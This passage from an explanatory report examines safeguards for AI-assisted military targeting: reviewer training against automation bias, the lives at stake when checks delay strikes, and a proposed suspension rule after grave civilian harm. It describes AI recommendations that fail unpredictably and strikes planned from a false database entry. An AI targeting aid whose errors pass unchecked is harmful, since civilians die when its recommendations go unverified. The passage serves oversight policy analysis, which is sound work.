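Training addresses automation bias and gaps in knowledge. Oliverio reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked at the September hearing for specialised training for people who work with targeting systems. Chapa pointed out that statistical AI can fail in ways ordinary software does not, for example by giving a very different answer after a small change in the input. A reviewer who does not know this may expect a system that was right yesterday to be right about a similar picture today.

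People seem to learn more from seeing a decision aid fail than from being warned that it can. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people running a simulated process plant, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey let some trainees see their decision aid make rare mistakes. Those trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Similarly, Skitka's students benefited from learning about errors but not from orders to verify everything.

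Training reviewers to doubt the system costs relatively little, but the effect may fade when a system goes months without a visible mistake. Training also cannot protect a reviewer from a commander who wants faster approvals, so a lieutenant who has learned to doubt Maven still needs permission to voice that doubt.

Making reviewers more doubtful does not always improve their decisions. Suppose a course raises the share of wrong recommendations they catch from 62 to 72 per cent, but also makes them reject another 5 per cent of correct ones. At 600 recommendations a day, they would stop three more wrong strikes and reject 28 or 29 more valid targets. That trade-off may be good in a crowded city but terrible when the targets are rockets about to launch. The West Point cadets already missed many chances to correct themselves, and a course that teaches only suspicion could make that worse.

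### When checking costs lives

Delay is the most serious objection to nearly all these remedies. Suppose a headquarters receives 100 recommendations to strike mobile launchers. Five recommendations are wrong, and the 95 real launchers leave at random times, after 30 minutes on average. A ten-minute check that catches 90 per cent of errors would prevent an average of 4.5 wrong strikes, but about 27 of the real launchers would drive off before it ended.

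If each wrong strike kills three civilians, the check saves 13 or 14 people. If a tenth of the launchers that escape go on to fire and each kills two people, about five people die because of the delay. If half of them fire, 27 people die and the check does more harm than good. For buildings that will still be there tomorrow, the same check loses no targets.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish time pressure that is inherent in a situation from time pressure that commanders create. A nuclear missile typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch, and verifying an AI warning may use up whatever time the AI saved. When time is inherently short, long checks make little sense, and improved sensors and training beforehand are better remedies. In Gaza, Amoroso and colleagues think, commanders created the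 pressure by pushing people to match the software's pace. A commander can relieve that kind of pressure by asking for fewer strikes.

A force that reviewed targets more slowly could also still strike far more of them than it used to. According to CSIS, the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets in Iran was ten times what was possible before Maven. If better checks had halved that number, the force would still have struck five times as many as before. How much the other 500 strikes mattered depends on what the targets were. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Iran was still attacking American forces almost nine months after the war began. That weakens the assumption that each strike given up is a serious loss, though it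 does not prove the extra strikes were useless.

The comparison also has to include the mistakes people make without AI. CSIS notes that some drone footage went entirely unreviewed before Maven. Human reviewers also passed the Minab school several times. Without the software, analysts would again have more video than they could review. A safeguard is worth having if people and software together make fewer serious errors with it than without it, including missed threats.

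### A pause after grave civilian harm

Most of these remedies apply before a strike, but Brian Hudson proposes one for afterwards in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece for Foreign Policy In Focus. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation. Hudson borrows the idea from software engineering, where some teams stop releasing new features once a service has failed more often than an agreed limit.

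Pausing the system after a wrong strike is meant to keep the same error from recurring. If a bad confidence threshold or an old database caused the strike, the same fault may affect other targets on the list. The prospect of a pause also gives commanders a reason to prevent harm, because after a wrong strike they would lose the use of a tool they value. Hudson notes that the Red Cross has recommended re-testing or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or legality. There is no direct evidence that pauses make AI-assisted targeting safer.

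The closest precedent for a stop rule is the US Air Force's 2003 restriction on Patriot batteries, which left them unable to intercept most ballistic missiles. A sensible rule would exempt missile defence and allow strikes against immediate threats.

It would also have to suspend the right thing. Switching off Maven after Minab would have left the false database entry in place, and staff would have gone on planning strikes from it by hand. Halting strikes on fixed sites with old data would have been narrower and more useful. At the Iran campaign's average pace, even stopping every strike for three days would have deferred about 1,000 of them. If 1 per cent of those were wrong and reviewers used the time to find the fault, the pause would have prevented about ten wrong strikes.

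The hardest part is deciding who can trigger the pause. The force that carried out the strike holds most of the evidence and has the strongest reason to wait for more. More than nine months after Minab, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so a pause that depended on an official finding would not have started. Hudson's wording, "credible evidence", would allow outside investigators, such as those who identified 157 of the dead by name, to start the process. Congress would still have to say who judges whether the evidence is credible and how quickly they must decide.
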